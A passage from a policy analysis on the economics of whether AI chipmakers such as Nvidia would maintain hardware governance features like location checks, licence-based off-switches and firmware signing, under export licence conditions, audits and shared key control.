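The chips Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules are an exception to this pattern, since there is no sign that it secretly restored their speed. These are the only limits in Nvidia's record that a government demanded and that clearly made the product worse. They suggest that Nvidia will keep a costly limit when the law makes dropping it more expensive, but will look for the least restrictive version the law allows.

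### A feature that pays only under an export licence

A hypothetical example shows how the law can change the outcome. A chipmaker is considering a location check for its foreign customers. The check would protect $20 million a year in profit from customers who value it as a deterrent to theft. It would also drive away customers who bring in $300 million a year in profit, and it would cost $30 million a year to maintain. If the law doesn't require the check, the chipmaker is $310 million a year better off without it.

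Now suppose that the government makes a working check a condition of the chipmaker's licence to export to a group of countries where it earns $2 billion a year. If the government catches the chipmaker dropping or disabling the check, it suspends the licence for a year. F is then $2 billion, and the chipmaker keeps the check if

20 + p × 2,000 > 330, or p > 0.155.

Dropping the check is more profitable than keeping it until the chance of losing the licence reaches 15.5%. The expected penalty is $200 million at a 10% chance and $400 million at 20%.

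The threshold depends heavily on the size of the penalty. It also falls if the check drives away less business, for example because competitors have to include one too:

| Penalty for dropping the check | Chance needed if the check loses $300 million | Chance needed if it loses $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 million, the amount Nvidia paid the SEC in 2022 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
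| $500 million | 62% | 22% |
| $2 billion | 15.5% | 5.5% |

An ordinary fine would therefore not deter the chipmaker in this example, even if it were certain to pay. Losing access to a market is a much stronger threat.

The chance of a penalty, p, can also fall after a chip is sold. Before granting a licence, officials can test the chip and refuse if the check is missing, so p is close to 1. Years after the sale, they may have no way of knowing that an update has weakened the check. A licence condition is therefore better at getting a feature into a chip than at keeping it effective.

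The chipmaker might also find a cheaper way to comply. If a weaker check satisfies the wording of the licence and drives away only $50 million of business, it saves the chipmaker $250 million a year with no risk of a penalty. Nvidia made a similar choice with the A800, when it reduced the chip's data exchange speed but not its computing power.

The penalty also may not last. Suspending Nvidia's exports would hurt an industry that the US government wants to support, and the government would lose its 25% fee on any H200 sales to China that it stopped. Governments also withdraw rules. A US executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report large training runs, and another order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If the licence condition in the example lapsed, pF would return to zero and the chipmaker would again gain $310 million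 by dropping the check.

### What researchers would offer chipmakers

Researchers usually call governance features hardware-enabled mechanisms, and some cite the mining limiter as a precedent. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed firmware that would occasionally record a fingerprint of the AI model a chip was training, so that inspectors could later check whether the company had described its training honestly. Chipmakers would have to sign only firmware that kept these records, and Shavit compares this in a footnote to how Nvidia enforced its mining limit. In the next footnote, Shavit warns that chips might need rollback protection if the chipmaker had ever signed firmware that didn't keep the records. Nvidia had this problem with driver 470.05, which it had signed and could not recall.

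Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which offered researchers $2 million to $10 million, also mentions the limiter. It describes Nvidia as still restricting mining, even though Nvidia removed the limiter in 2022 and the document cites work from 2025. Both works use the limiter to show that such a mechanism is technically possible, which is reasonable even though miners eventually defeated most versions. But the limiter is a poor precedent for a mechanism that has to last, and neither passage mentions that Nvidia removed it.

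CNAS chose different precedents for its December 2024 working paper. Apple uses hardware security to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, Google uses it to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and game companies use it to prevent cheating. In each case, the company that maintains the system benefits from it. These examples show that hardware checks can last for years in commercial products, but they are weak evidence that a company would keep a check that costs it sales.

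Earlier in the year, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had addressed that problem by recommending "advance export market commitments". The idea came from vaccine policy, where a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. The Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to certain foreign markets if they built specified security features into their chips. This would require no public money, because chipmakers' reward would be revenue they would otherwise lose to export controls. Companies that started early could also benefit by being ready to sell under the new terms before their competitors.

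In the December paper's example, Commerce could normally approve licences for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam if the chips have secure location verification, and normally refuse them if they don't. An analyst applying the condition could count the profit from these markets in V, because the feature protects it, or in F, because the chipmaker would lose it by dropping the feature. Counting it in both would make the feature look more secure than it is.

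O'Gara and colleagues agree that a larger pool of customers could persuade companies to adopt such mechanisms, but caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before removing existing export controls. They think it more feasible for good mechanisms to keep controls from spreading to more countries. This is a weaker incentive because the company would only keep customers it already has, and it works only if the company believes the government would otherwise impose new controls.

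rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes cutting the number of chips that exporters can send to less trusted countries under an existing exception. Exporters could send more, up to the original limit of 1,700, if the additional chips had a "High Security" certificate. This would explicitly threaten chipmakers with losing part of their existing market unless they had chips certified. Commerce could offer a similar arrangement under the licence requirement it announced in November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries, but it has not done so.

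Chipmakers can deploy governance features quickly through firmware because it is easy to change, but this also makes the features easy to weaken later. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips might support offline licensing within a year if they could verify firmware, block rollbacks and store data securely. He thought this might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Longview prioritized mechanisms that chipmakers could add through firmware updates or fit to existing chips.

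Other researchers doubt that commercial incentives will be enough. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that hardware security is expensive and doesn't necessarily generate much revenue. Its example is flexHEG, a design for a secure processor that would check an AI chip's work against agreed rules. The project had received about $4 million and produced an early prototype, but nobody was actively working on it when the post appeared. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that legal liability creates economic incentives that technical safeguards alone do not. It suggests measures such as export penalties for suppliers that take part in smuggling.

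*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses the conflict of interest most directly, though for cloud companies rather than chipmakers. A cloud company could refuse computing power to customers who break safety rules, but it earns money by selling access, so it has a reason to be too lenient. The paper therefore suggests that regulators make the decisions and the companies carry them out. The same reasoning applies to a chipmaker that decides which customers need a location check or how strict the check should be.

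### Relying less on the chipmaker

A chipmaker can weaken a feature by changing its code, neglecting it, or leaving it out of the next chip. No single design prevents all three, and every design has drawbacks.

Building the feature into the silicon prevents the chipmaker from changing it later. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in a chip, each of which would check for an up-to-date authorisation. Ansari explains that each block would control an essential piece of the chip's circuitry and stop it from working when the authorisation ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The factory would permanently fix the keys for checking authorisations in the chip's memory, so the chipmaker could not substitute its own keys in an update.

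The same permanence would make mistakes expensive. If someone stole the private key for issuing authorisations, the owners of the affected chips might have to replace them. A fixed limit can also become outdated. When the US changed its rules, Nvidia could not adjust the H20s it had already made. Owners can sometimes undo permanent settings too, as Kate did by disturbing the voltage of used mining cards to reverse their fuses. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room for defences against such attacks. The chipmaker could also leave the blocks out of its next generation of chips unless a law required them.

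Giving outsiders some of the signing keys, as in Petrie and Aarne's design, would limit the chipmaker's control while still allowing updates. A regulator and an independent laboratory might have to sign Nvidia's firmware too. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed an earlier version with an open-source design under multilateral control. Sastry and colleagues discuss a more drastic use of shared keys, in which a large training run could start only after every party had signed. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to open.

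Sastry and colleagues also raise the main objection, that everyone with a veto gains the power to block useful progress. For firmware, a veto could delay an urgent security repair. Suppose each of five key holders is available to sign on 95% of days. If all five must sign, an update can go out on only 77% of days. If any three are enough, it can go out on 99.9% of days, but three holders could then agree to weaken the feature over the objections of the other two. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what should happen when a holder doesn't respond.

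Shared keys would not stop Nvidia from neglecting the system, because outsiders can refuse to sign a bad update but can't make Nvidia's engineers fix a bypass. A licence that expires would give Nvidia a stronger reason to maintain the system. Ansari describes a scheme by the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a current licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. If Nvidia stopped supporting the system, customers' chips would slow down and the customers would complain. RAND considers the scheme similar to processors Intel has already sold, which have features that customers pay to unlock.

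An expiring licence only helps if someone other than Nvidia decides how long it lasts. Otherwise Nvidia could issue licences that last for decades, and the check would have little practical effect. The scheme would also alarm customers who already fear that a foreign government could switch off their chips, so L would probably be much higher than for a simple location check. A reader of Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that if a data centre blocks outside connections, its chips can't receive remote instructions and must either ignore the restriction or stop working. Offline licensing doesn't need a constant connection, but someone still has to deliver new licences before the old ones run out.

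Outside audits raise p, the chance that a chipmaker is penalised for weakening a feature. In the invented example, a one-in-five chance of auditors discovering the change would be enough if the government then suspended the licence. Shavit calculated that inspectors checking 771 of a company's 100,000 H100s each year would have a 90% chance of detecting a rule-breaking training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. He expected one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

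These inspections would check chip owners using records made by the chipmaker's firmware. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and a customer could collude to build in a way to turn off the recording. Auditors would therefore also have to examine the firmware, ideally before each release, and confirm that customers' chips were running the version they had approved. There are far fewer firmware versions than chips, so this could be cheaper than inspecting data centres, but it would require experts with access to Nvidia's confidential designs. Sastry and colleagues warn that the more information outsiders are given, the more opportunities there are for trade secrets to leak.

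Nvidia would have less reason to drop a feature if its competitors had to include it too. Customers who disliked Nvidia's location check could no longer avoid it by switching to AMD, so fewer would leave. If this reduced the lost business in the example from $300 million to $100 million, the chance of a $2 billion penalty would need to be only 5.5% to justify keeping the check. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act as covering high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, so the act would not single out Nvidia.

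But a US law would not bind Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, and they could advertise that their chips have no American tracking. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology. An equal duty would also burden smaller American companies more, because a location system costs about the same to develop however many chips a company sells. Nvidia already has one, so it might gain an advantage if Commerce based the common standard on Fleet Intelligence.
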